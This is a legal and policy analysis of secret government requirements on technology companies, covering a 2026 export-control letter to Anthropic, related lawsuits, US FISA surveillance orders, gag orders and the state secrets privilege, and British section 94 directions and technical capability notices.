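Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible, unlike the one behind the Pentagon's earlier attempt to blacklist Anthropic. His view carries some weight because he filed a brief supporting Anthropic in that dispute. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

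All this is a better argument for a short emergency order than for the letter Lutnick sent. Officials had no need to hide the details of the bypass from the company that had to fix it. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things, switching off Fable 5 would have given little protection. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable capabilities. Two weeks later it did ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, but without an export-control letter.

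The letter also affected companies that never received one. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. Critics of the voluntary review had already inferred that export controls were the threat behind it, and Kessler, whose bureau administers those controls, had now made the same connection. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

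### Who could take the letter to court

A company can normally sue a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the judge may set aside a decision that breaks a statute, skips a required procedure or has no reasonable basis. 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act from those provisions. So Anthropic could not have won such a suit by showing that the letter was arbitrary.

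The exemption does not cover section 552, so BIS must in principle still publish its general export rules, but that duty is little help against a letter to one company.

BIS regulations generally let a company appeal to the under secretary. In this case that would have meant asking Kessler to overrule Lutnick, his boss.

Courts have left room for two other kinds of claim. One is that the department exceeded its powers under the statute, but the company must show a very clear violation. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington refused a preliminary injunction to a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had blacklisted over forced labour, because the company had not shown such a violation. A challenger to the Anthropic letter would have better evidence, including the three advisory opinions. However, these show that BIS changed its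 mind about remote access, not that Congress forbade the change.

A company can also claim that the government violated the Constitution. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring such claims unless Congress has very clearly said so. The most useful precedent on secret evidence is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), from the same appeals court. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near US Navy training airspace. President Obama ordered it to sell them on national security grounds. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that they could still review how he had reached it.

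The court ruled for Ralls, holding that due process required the government to tell the company about the official action, show it the unclassified evidence behind the action and let it reply before taking its property. Ralls had no right to the classified evidence, and the court did not question the president's judgement about the risk. The parties settled the following year.

Under *Ralls*, Anthropic could have asked for more than a verbal description of the bypass. Relying on a private company's report does not make it classified, so officials might have had to hand over the Amazon researchers' work. But Ralls was losing its property, while Anthropic kept its models and lost permission to export them. The Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that nobody has a vested right to carry on foreign commerce. Anthropic would have to argue that the letter had in effect closed its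 American business too. The government would answer that Anthropic had chosen to cut off its American customers. It could also claim urgency, since due process sometimes allows officials to act first and hear objections afterwards.

Anthropic does not appear to have sued over the letter. It was meeting officials almost every day and had confidentially filed to go public, so it probably valued a quick settlement more than a legal precedent.

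### The customer's lawsuit

One of Anthropic's customers, the American legal software company Legion LegalTech, did sue. It filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion had a contract to use Fable 5, which it described in its complaint as "integral to building and operating its platform", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

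Legion employs developers in Canada, so the ban applied directly to part of its workforce. A court might still have asked whether Anthropic, rather than the government, had cut the company off. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion's pre-emptive argument that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had only obeyed a command under threat of enforcement. Legion also argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, and that the model's answers are informational materials.

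A due process claim would be harder for Legion than for Anthropic. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's funding, because the effect on them was indirect. Customers of an AI company are in a similar position, although the foreign nationals among them could argue that the letter named them as a class.

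No court appears to have ruled on any of this. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and will presumably argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could cite *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List after the government had removed him from it, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back. Since the Commerce Department expressly reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement on Anthropic, Legion has a reasonable case for continuing.

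### Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon

Anthropic had already gone to court over a different government action. In late 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. He also banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

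These measures were mostly public, unlike the export-control letter. But they raised the same problems of notice and evidence, and the courts have ruled on them. The Pentagon used two statutes that must be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March and final judgment on 27 August (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures Anthropic was challenging had been taken. The memorandum relied on the idea that Anthropic could tamper with Claude through a back door after the military had installed it. By the time of the judgment, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.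 Its remaining claim was that it "cannot trust Anthropic", based partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The judge concluded that officials were violating the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. In such a case, the plaintiff must first show that its speech was a reason for the punishment, and the government must then show that it would have done the same without the speech. The government's conduct made that difficult to show. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using emergency production powers to compel its services, which would have meant that the company was essential to national security. Immediately after he called it a threat, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract and telling Anthropic that "we are very close here".

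On the question of notice, Judge Lin held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to a fair process before the government damaged its business, and that officials had shown no urgency that excused skipping it. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, and that the designation was arbitrary. Anthropic lost its claim that the government had violated the separation of powers, and some claims against individual agencies. The judge cancelled the designation under that statute and the wider ban on contractors, and barred the government from enforcing either.

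The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation. In April it refused to suspend it while the case continued. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 25 September it rejected Anthropic's challenge. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. The court also found no violation of due process or free speech, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had written the *Ralls* opinion, dissented over the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

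The rulings differ partly because Judge Lin was considering a much broader set of measures, including a ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. But the courts also disagreed about how far to trust officials. She treated their contradictory behaviour as evidence of a hidden motive, while the appeals court let officials judge the risk.

Both disputes are unresolved. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, and that request was still pending in mid-November. The government appealed the California injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal to wait for the Washington ruling. Neither court appears to have made a further decision by December.

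A developer claiming that an export-control letter was retaliation could draw on Judge Lin's reasoning. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter as vindicating the Pentagon's decision to throw Anthropic out, which a judge might see as a sign of hostility. But Hegseth did not sign the letter, and the reported bypass gave the Commerce Department a separate reason to act.

The developer would mainly struggle to find out what happened inside the government. Anthropic succeeded in California largely because the government had to file an administrative record, which contained the thin memorandum and months of e-mails. Section 4821 removes the kind of lawsuit that normally produces such a record. A judge hearing a constitutional claim could still order the government to disclose evidence, but the developer would first have to make a plausible case without it, and officials could ask to show the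 most sensitive parts to the judge alone.

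## Secret surveillance orders and secret readings of the law in the United States

A phone or internet company that receives a surveillance order usually has to obey it without disclosing it, whereas Anthropic could announce its export-control letter on the evening it arrived. The United States has been checking secret requirements for longer in surveillance than in any other field. It has had a special court for this since 1978, and Congress has reformed that court several times, mostly after something embarrassing became public.

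### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret in Washington. The court has eleven members, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US spy agencies. The Chief Justice selects the members from among federal district judges. Three other judges hear appeals on a court of review, and a case can go from there to the Supreme Court.

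In a typical case before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, only government lawyers appear. To approve a wiretap on a suspected spy, for example, the judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court received 352 applications in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Activities of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts for 2024*.

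The court's low rejection rate is a poor measure of its scrutiny, though critics have long cited it in calling the court a rubber stamp. The government often changes or withdraws a proposed application after a judge objects, and the Department of Justice's figures miss most of these cases because they count only final applications. In 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told Congress that about a quarter of the applications in one three-month period had changed substantially after the court looked at them.

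Section 702 of FISA, added in 2008, works on a much larger scale. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that sets out how agencies will choose foreign targets abroad and handle what they collect. The court can approve these procedures for up to a year, but it doesn't approve individual targets. The Director's office estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025.

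The two officials then send directives to communications companies. A directive is compulsory, as Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026) explains. The company must hand over communications for the phone numbers and e-mail addresses that the agencies select, and must keep the surveillance secret. Some of the methods are secret too. Grayer (2026), in *FISA*, notes that a federal privacy board's public report mentioned, but did not describe, a "highly sensitive technique" that was authorised only in 2022.

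A company can challenge a directive in the surveillance court, but its customers have very little chance of doing so. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 by lawyers and journalists because they couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their communications. Prosecutors must notify a criminal defendant before using evidence derived from this surveillance, but ODNI reports that none of the notices in 2023, 2024 or 2025 involved section 702. In practice, several hundred thousand targets, and the Americans who talk to them, rely heavily for protection on companies that have little to gain from challenging a directive.

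### Yahoo's refusal

In 2007 the government sent Yahoo directives under the Protect America Act, a temporary predecessor of section 702, requiring it to help monitor certain customers without warrants. Yahoo refused, and in November the government asked the surveillance court to compel it to comply.

Yahoo's lawyers held security clearances but couldn't read much of the government's case, which was in a classified appendix that only the judge saw. Yahoo asked for a copy redacted to the level of its lawyers' clearances. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court did not order the government to provide one, because the statute did not require it.

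The court ruled for the government on 25 April 2008. ZwillGen, the law firm that represented Yahoo, described what happened next in *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014). Yahoo's lawyers first read the decision four days later and were not allowed to take notes. They received a copy on 5 May, and the government wanted to know the same day whether Yahoo would comply.

Yahoo appealed instead. The government then asked the court to fine the company at least $250,000 a day and to double the amount every week. Four weeks of noncompliance would have cost Yahoo at least $26.25 million, and the next four another $420 million. The Director of National Intelligence also told the court, in a declaration that Yahoo could not see, that delay "could cause great harm to the United States". The court refused to suspend its order during the appeal, and Yahoo began to comply.

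### What the appeal court decided

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review began *In re Directives* (2008) by deciding whether Yahoo could sue over its customers' Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches. People usually can't sue over someone else's rights, and the government argued that Yahoo couldn't either. The court held that Yahoo could, because Congress had let companies challenge the legality of a directive without limiting the grounds. ZwillGen points out that if the government had won, nobody could have challenged the surveillance until prosecutors used the results against a defendant. In later cases, the government argued that only companies could sue.

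Yahoo lost on everything else. The Supreme Court had allowed some searches without a warrant, such as drug tests for railway workers, when they served a purpose beyond ordinary policing. The judges in Yahoo's case thought that foreign intelligence was similar and that requiring warrants would slow down urgent work, so they recognised an exception for surveillance of foreign powers and their agents abroad.

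The surveillance still had to be reasonable. Yahoo argued that it wasn't, mainly because no judge approved individual targets and the Act did not require officials to specify them in advance. The judges replied that a "matrix of safeguards" made up for this, including rules for choosing targets, limits on keeping Americans' information, and a finding by the Attorney General of probable cause against any American the agencies targeted abroad. The judges also relied on classified procedures, which the government had never given to Yahoo, to answer its complaint that the targeting was not specific enough.

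The judges also noted that Yahoo had presented "no evidence of any actual harm" and little sign of a serious risk of error. But Yahoo was poorly placed to find such evidence. The classified appendix included an earlier decision in which the surveillance court had reviewed the targeting procedures under a very lenient standard. ZwillGen says that Yahoo, had it seen the decision, could have used it to show how flaws in the procedures might affect people. The judges also accepted the government's assurance that it kept no database of information collected incidentally from Americans, which Yahoo could not check.

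However, Yahoo had protections that AI developers lack under Executive Order 14409. A statute gave it the right to challenge the directives, its lawyers could read some classified material, and independent judges read the rest.

The court of review published a redacted opinion in January 2009 that did not name Yahoo, so other companies knew that someone had lost but not whom to ask about it. The government first told Yahoo's lawyers to expect to stay silent about the case for 25 years. The wait was much shorter because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked many of the agency's documents in June 2013. Within days, Yahoo asked the court to release the papers, and the government soon agreed to let the company be named.

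Releasing the rest of the documents took three years, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. Yahoo (2013) complained that the government planned to redact the documents without consulting it, although Yahoo's lawyers with security clearances already had some of them. The government released more than 1,500 pages in September 2014. ODNI (2014) argued in a statement accompanying the release that Congress had since added safeguards, including a requirement that a judge approve before agencies target an American abroad. The government released the last documents in 2016, eight years after the ruling.

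### The secret meaning of "relevant"

Yahoo at least knew what the government wanted from it. Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI ask the surveillance court for an order to produce "any tangible things", such as business records. From 2006 the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an authorised investigation. Most people reading the law would have taken it to cover a suspect's phone records, or perhaps those of the suspect's friends.

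In May 2006 the court accepted a far broader reading. The government argued that the records of nearly everyone's calls were relevant to terrorism investigations, because some of the records would reveal unknown terrorists and the NSA could find those records only by searching the whole collection. Phone companies then delivered daily records of who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. The orders forbade the companies to mention them. Analysts were supposed to search the database only for numbers they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. They searched for fewer than 300 numbers in 2012.

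The public learned about the programme on 5 June 2013, when the *Guardian* published an order, leaked by Snowden, to a Verizon subsidiary. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a customer of the subsidiary, so it could prove what the plaintiffs in the *Amnesty* case had been unable to prove, and it sued within a week.

In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York held that section 215 did not authorise the programme. Judge Gerard Lynch called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The government had compared its orders to grand jury subpoenas, which can be very broad, but subpoenas are limited to a particular investigation and usually to a particular period, and these orders were not. The statute also excluded "threat assessments", the preliminary inquiries that come before an investigation. That exclusion would have no effect if officials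 could collect all the records before they had a reason to.

The court did not decide whether the programme violated the Constitution. It left the programme running because section 215 was about to expire and Congress was debating what to do. In June 2015 Congress banned bulk collection under the section but allowed a six-month transition. When the surveillance court approved collection for those months, it wrote that it was not bound by the New York ruling and disagreed with it, and the two courts never resolved the disagreement.

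### Why nobody stopped it sooner

President Obama defended the programme in 2013 by pointing out that all three branches of government had approved it. Fourteen judges had renewed the orders 34 times, and Congress had extended section 215 in 2010 and 2011 after officials gave it a classified description of the programme. This was a serious defence, since few secret programmes have been seen by so many people outside the executive.

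The approvals meant less than their number suggests. The judges heard only from the government, because no phone company challenged the orders in those years. No judge wrote an opinion explaining why the records counted as relevant until August 2013, after the leak. So each renewal could rest on the previous one without anyone setting out the argument and exposing its weak points.

Members of Congress could read the classified description only in a secure room and couldn't take notes away. In 2011 the House intelligence committee didn't offer it to the rest of the House. The appeals court in New York refused to infer that Congress had endorsed an interpretation that many of its members had never seen. Jim Sensenbrenner, the congressman who had introduced the Patriot Act, filed a brief supporting the ACLU.

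The senators who understood the programme could not explain it publicly. Ron Wyden of Oregon warned the Senate in 2011 that when Americans discovered how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was wrong but couldn't say so in public. The Justice Department's inspector general had also examined section 215 in reports in 2007 and 2008, but the public versions did not reveal the bulk collection.

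The surveillance court was much better at checking whether the NSA followed the rules. In January 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been comparing each day's new records with a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only about 1,900 had met the required standard of suspicion. Judge Walton concluded that the NSA had broken the privacy rules so often that this part of the system "has never functioned effectively". For several months he made the NSA ask the court's permission for almost every search. The court had found a serious breach of the rules in a programme that, on the New York court's reading, had no legal basis. An auditor of a secret AI requirement could easily do the same, checking compliance with a requirement that has no legal basis.

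The court's approval did not show that the programme worked. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation.

Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, though the government can still use it for older investigations and offences. ODNI reports three such orders in 2025, which produced records involving 268,369 phone numbers, e-mail addresses and similar identifiers. Bulk collection is banned, and each order must now name something specific, such as a person or an account. Collections can still be rather large because the total includes everyone in contact with the targets.

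### Outside advocates and published opinions

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 tried to fix the two most obvious problems. When an application raises a new or significant question of law, the surveillance court must now appoint an outside expert, called an *amicus curiae* or "friend of the court", unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. Officials must also review every opinion containing a significant interpretation of law and publish as much of it as they can. If they can't publish any of it, they must release a summary.

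The advocates have had some success. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, a former prosecutor, argued that the FBI should not be able to search section 702 data so freely for information about Americans. The court rejected her argument. In 2018 other advocates raised related objections, and the court agreed that the FBI's procedures were inadequate. It described searches on tens of thousands of people with no apparent connection to foreign intelligence. The government appealed, lost on the central point in 2019 and changed its procedures. The 2018 opinion became public about a year after the court issued it.

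This probably would not have happened in 2006, when nobody would have argued the other side. However, an advocate who loses cannot appeal, and the court decides whether a question is new enough to need an advocate. ODNI notes that the court can also appoint an *amicus* to advise on technology or intelligence collection, so an *amicus* does not always oppose the government. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must publicly report each year how many *amici* the court appointed and how often it found an appointment inappropriate.

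Advocates are less useful when an application raises familiar legal questions but gets the facts wrong. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved the wiretapping of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, without appointing an advocate. The inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. Congress responded in 2024 by requiring the government to certify that its applications are complete and to include evidence in the target's favour. The court must also appoint attorneys to review some applications, and it can now appoint several advocates to one case.

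The same law gave officials 180 days to review a significant opinion for release, but its first results are not encouraging. The court approved the current section 702 certification on 17 March 2026, so if its decision contained a significant interpretation, the review was due by mid-September. In April the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee asked for the order within 15 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The order was still unpublished in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community-run site anoni.net. Outsiders can do little to speed this up. The ACLU relied on the First Amendment to ask the surveillance courts for older opinions, but the court of review held that it had no power to hear the request, and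 the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2021.

### The wider definition of a provider

The 2024 law also contained a provision that most members of Congress could not fully understand. Section 702 applies to an "electronic communication service provider". In 2022 a company persuaded the surveillance court that it didn't fit this definition. The court of review agreed the following year and suggested that Congress could change the law if the ruling left an unintended gap. The published opinions conceal the company's name and business, but the *New York Times* later reported that the dispute concerned a data centre for cloud computing.

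Congress responded by adding "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. The new definition excludes hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. These exclusions show how broad it is, because a rule that covered only data centres would not need them. Critics warned that it might still cover office landlords or technicians who repair routers. These critics included Marc Zwillinger, who had represented Yahoo and had since become one of the surveillance court's outside advisers.

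Supporters reasonably argued that foreign targets should not be protected just because their messages sit in a kind of facility that did not exist when Congress wrote the old definition. Naming the facility in the new definition might have revealed to those targets where the government could not look. To reassure senators, the Justice Department promised in April 2024 to apply the new wording only to the type of company involved in the court case. But the public couldn't tell what type that was, and a later administration could abandon the promise. A Senate committee approved a narrower definition that summer, but Congress left it out of the final bill.

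Among AI companies, the change probably matters most to those that run data centres. A developer that stores its customers' chatbot conversations may well have already counted as a provider under the old definition.

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress extended it twice for short periods, but couldn't agree on whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' communications. The section lapsed at the end of 12 June (Michigan Public, 2026), a few hours after Anthropic received its letter. The law automatically repealed all of Title VII, the part of FISA that contains both section 702 and the wider definition.

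Existing orders and directives nonetheless remain in force until they expire. The Congressional Research Service explains that Title VII still governs them, that companies keep their protection from lawsuits, and that the court can hold companies in contempt for disobeying. The Brennan Center, a legal think tank that wants tighter limits on surveillance, calculates that collection can continue until March 2027. It relies partly on Yahoo's case, in which the surveillance court held that the directives still bound Yahoo even though the Protect America Act had expired during the case, in February 2008.

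The wider definition therefore seems to still apply to directives the government had already issued. However, Defense One (2026) reported uncertainty about whether agencies could begin monitoring new foreign targets under the existing certifications. If companies stop cooperating, the surveillance court will have to decide, and it may do so in secret.

In November the government asked Congress to restore the law, and supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil liberties groups objected to passing it that way without a proper debate. One pending bill, S. 3893, would require warrants for searches about Americans and narrow the definition of a provider. Another, H.R. 8035, would restore section 702 unchanged. Neither had become law by early December.

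### Gag orders

The FBI can use a national security letter to demand phone, internet, bank and credit records without court approval, but not the content of messages. ODNI's figures show between 8,865 and 11,158 letters a year from 2023 to 2025. The recipient usually can't tell anyone about the letter except its lawyers and the people it needs to carry out the demand. The Justice Department's inspector general found gag orders in 97 percent of a sample of letters from 2006.

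Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a national security letter in 2004 and sued under the name John Doe. He could not tell Congress or the press about his experience during the debate over the law. In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York held that the First Amendment did not allow the FBI to silence recipients on its word alone. If a recipient objects, the government must go to court and give a good reason to believe that disclosure would cause harm, for example by alerting a suspect.

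Merrill identified himself in 2010 but could not publish the full letter until 2015. It showed that the FBI had claimed the power to obtain a customer's web browsing history, online purchases and location data without a warrant. The gag had hidden the FBI's interpretation of the statute as well as its interest in one customer. Knowing that interpretation could have helped other companies decide whether to resist.

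Congress wrote the court's procedure into law in 2015. A recipient can now notify the government that it objects, and the government then has 30 days to ask a judge to keep the gag in place. The FBI must also review gag orders itself, and its rules set those reviews for three years after it opens the investigation and again when it closes the investigation. If the FBI renews the gag at the three-year review and never formally closes the investigation, it doesn't have to review the gag again.

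In 2017 a federal appeals court in California upheld the revised system in a case brought by the phone company CREDO Mobile and the internet company Cloudflare. The judges applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a restriction on speech, but found the gags narrow enough because recipients could get them reviewed. They acknowledged the gaps in the FBI's own reviews but said a company could always go to court. However, most companies have no reason to pay lawyers to win the right to talk about an old letter.

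Companies can publish roughly how many national security demands they receive. The 2015 law lets them choose among several reporting formats, with wider numerical bands required for more detailed breakdowns by type of demand. A company that lists national security letters and FISA orders separately can report in bands of 1,000 for each half-year, starting with 0 to 999. A company can use the narrowest bands, which are 100 wide, only if it combines all types of demand into a single total for a whole year.

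Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact numbers. The government said exact figures would help foreign spies learn which services it was watching and when it had started. This is plausible for a small service whose count suddenly rises from zero, but less so for a company with hundreds of millions of users. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the appeals court in California accepted the government's reasons after reading classified evidence that Twitter's security-cleared lawyer could not see. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Still, even a wide band gives the public more information than it has about the reviews under Executive Order 14409.

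### The state secrets privilege

A company or customer who gets into an ordinary court may still face the state secrets privilege, which lets the head of a government department ask a judge to exclude evidence because disclosing it would endanger national security. If the case can't go on without that evidence, the judge dismisses it, even if the plaintiff might have been right.

The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians killed in a military aircraft crash wanted the accident report, and the government said it contained secrets. The Court accepted this claim without reading the report. The report, which became public about fifty years later, described mistakes in maintaining the aircraft and gave few details of the secret equipment on board. Judges can read disputed evidence in private, but *Reynolds* discourages them from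 insisting on seeing it when the danger of exposing secrets seems clear.

The state secrets privilege has ended challenges to publicly known surveillance. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015 for copying internet traffic as it passed through American networks. In 2021 a federal appeals court found that Wikimedia had enough evidence of the copying to proceed, but dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that FISA's procedure for judges to examine surveillance evidence in private does not replace the privilege.

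The most relevant case for AI developers may be *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a contract dispute. The Navy had cancelled a stealth aircraft project and wanted $1.35 billion back from two contractors. They answered that the Navy had withheld technical knowledge they needed, but they could not prove this without revealing secrets about stealth. The Supreme Court refused to decide who was at fault, so the contractors kept what they had already received but could not recover what they said the Navy still owed them. A developer that loses a classified contract because of a secret test might likewise find that no court will decide whether the test was fair, so how much the government had already paid would matter a great deal.

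## Secret notices to telecom and technology companies in Britain

The Telecommunications Act 1984, which privatised British Telecom, also gave British ministers the power to give telephone companies secret orders. Under section 94, a minister could direct an operator to do almost anything that seemed necessary for national security or for relations with a foreign government. The minister had to show each direction to Parliament unless disclosure would harm national security, foreign relations or somebody's commercial interests, and could also forbid the company to mention it. The Act did not require a judge's approval for a direction or set a date for it to expire.

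### Bulk data under section 94

Ministers used section 94 to collect communications data in bulk, from 2001 for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and from 2005 for MI5, its domestic security service. The data showed who had contacted whom, when, where and how, but not what they had said. For about nine years of this period, the NSA was also collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

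The government admitted the practice on 4 November 2015, when it published a draft of a new surveillance law. Privacy International, a campaign group, had already sued the agencies that June in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance by public bodies. According to Privacy International (2022), the government also released partly redacted versions of the agencies' rules for handling the data in November.

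In its first ruling, in October 2016, the tribunal held that section 94 allowed ministers to order companies to hand over the data, as New Law Journal's *Human rights* (2016) reported. But the European Convention on Human Rights requires any government interference with privacy to be "in accordance with the law", which means that people must be able to find out roughly what officials may do and there must be safeguards against abuse. The tribunal found that the bulk collection had been unlawful for more than a decade before November 2015, because the public could not have known about it and oversight was too weak. It found the collection lawful after the government admitted to it that month, even though the directions themselves were still secret.

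The government had to disclose the practice and its main safeguards, but not the orders themselves. If a secret AI requirement interfered with users' privacy, a British court applying the same test might let the government keep the details secret as long as the public knew that such requirements existed.

The 2016 ruling was too favourable to the government. In July 2018 the tribunal found that successive foreign secretaries had signed directions so general that GCHQ could in theory have demanded data that no minister had approved. Privacy International's *Legal judgment finds successive foreign secretaries unlawfully gave GCHQ free rein* describes this as a power to make "carte blanche" requests. According to Statewatch (2018), GCHQ's own safeguards meant that by November 2015 the foreign secretary was no longer delegating the decision in substance. But the wording remained unlawful until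 the government issued revised directions on 14 October 2016, three days before the tribunal's first ruling. The companies that received the directions could read the wording and so could have noticed the problem years earlier, but they had little reason to complain.

Privacy International also argued that the collection broke EU law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments could not make companies hand over such data indiscriminately, even for national security. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal applied that ruling in *Privacy International v SSFCA & Ors* (2021) and declared section 94 incompatible with EU law. By then Britain had left the EU and replaced the power.

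### How a technical capability notice works

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* replaced section 94 with several powers. The agencies now need a judge-approved warrant to collect communications data in bulk. Ministers can also give companies two kinds of secret notice. A national security notice requires a telecom operator in Britain to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary for national security. A technical capability notice requires a company to maintain the technical ability to comply with surveillance warrants.

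Encryption is the main source of controversy. If a company encrypts its customers' files so that even its own staff can't read them, a warrant for those files is nearly useless. A capability notice can require the company to keep a way to remove the encryption. The police still need a warrant or other authorisation for each investigation before they can read anything.

The Act's *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* sets out the procedure:

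1. The Home Secretary makes public regulations listing the kinds of duty a notice may impose, after consulting industry and an expert panel called the Technical Advisory Board. Anyone can therefore read the menu, but not what the Home Secretary has ordered from it.
2. The Home Secretary consults the company and considers the notice's likely benefits, the number of users, the cost, the technical feasibility and any other effects on the company.
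3. The Home Secretary decides whether the notice is necessary and proportionate.
4. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, reviews that decision. The commissioner asks whether the Home Secretary's conclusions were lawful and reasonable, as a court would in judicial review, and must consider privacy carefully. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the Home Secretary can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the most senior of these judges, to decide.
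5. The Home Secretary gives the company a written notice with a deadline. The company must comply, and neither it nor its staff may reveal the notice's existence or contents without the Home Secretary's permission.

The Home Secretary can enforce both duties by asking a court for an injunction. Notices can go to companies abroad, but a British court can enforce one against a foreign company only if it relates to interception or communications data, not if it relates only to hacking warrants.

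A company that objects can refer the notice back to the Home Secretary for review. The Technical Advisory Board then considers the technical requirements and the cost, and a judicial commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate. Both must let the company present evidence and must send it their conclusions. The Home Secretary makes the final decision but needs the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval to confirm or vary the notice.

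A company does not have to comply with a notice while it is under review. Until 2024, the company could also go on altering its service during the review, but Parliament has since barred it from making any change that would reduce its ability to help with warrants. The government worried that a company might use the review to introduce the encryption that the notice was meant to prevent. Companies worry that a slow review could block a security improvement before anyone has decided whether the notice is justified. Parliament partly addressed this by requiring a deadline for reviews, though the Home Secretary sets it by regulation and can extend it.

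The 2024 Act also created notification notices, which require a company to tell the government before it makes specified changes to its service. These are secret too, and the Home Secretary can issue one without a commissioner's approval.

The most useful new safeguard is that a capability notice now lapses after two years unless the Home Secretary renews it, with a commissioner's approval, or adds further requirements. However, the Act sets no end date for the ban on disclosure, so a company may have to stay silent about a notice that has lapsed. The rules on American gag orders, by contrast, provide for periodic reviews.

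### The first notice to Apple

On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Home Secretary had served Apple with a capability notice in January. The notice reportedly required Apple to be able to view any user's fully encrypted material, anywhere in the world.

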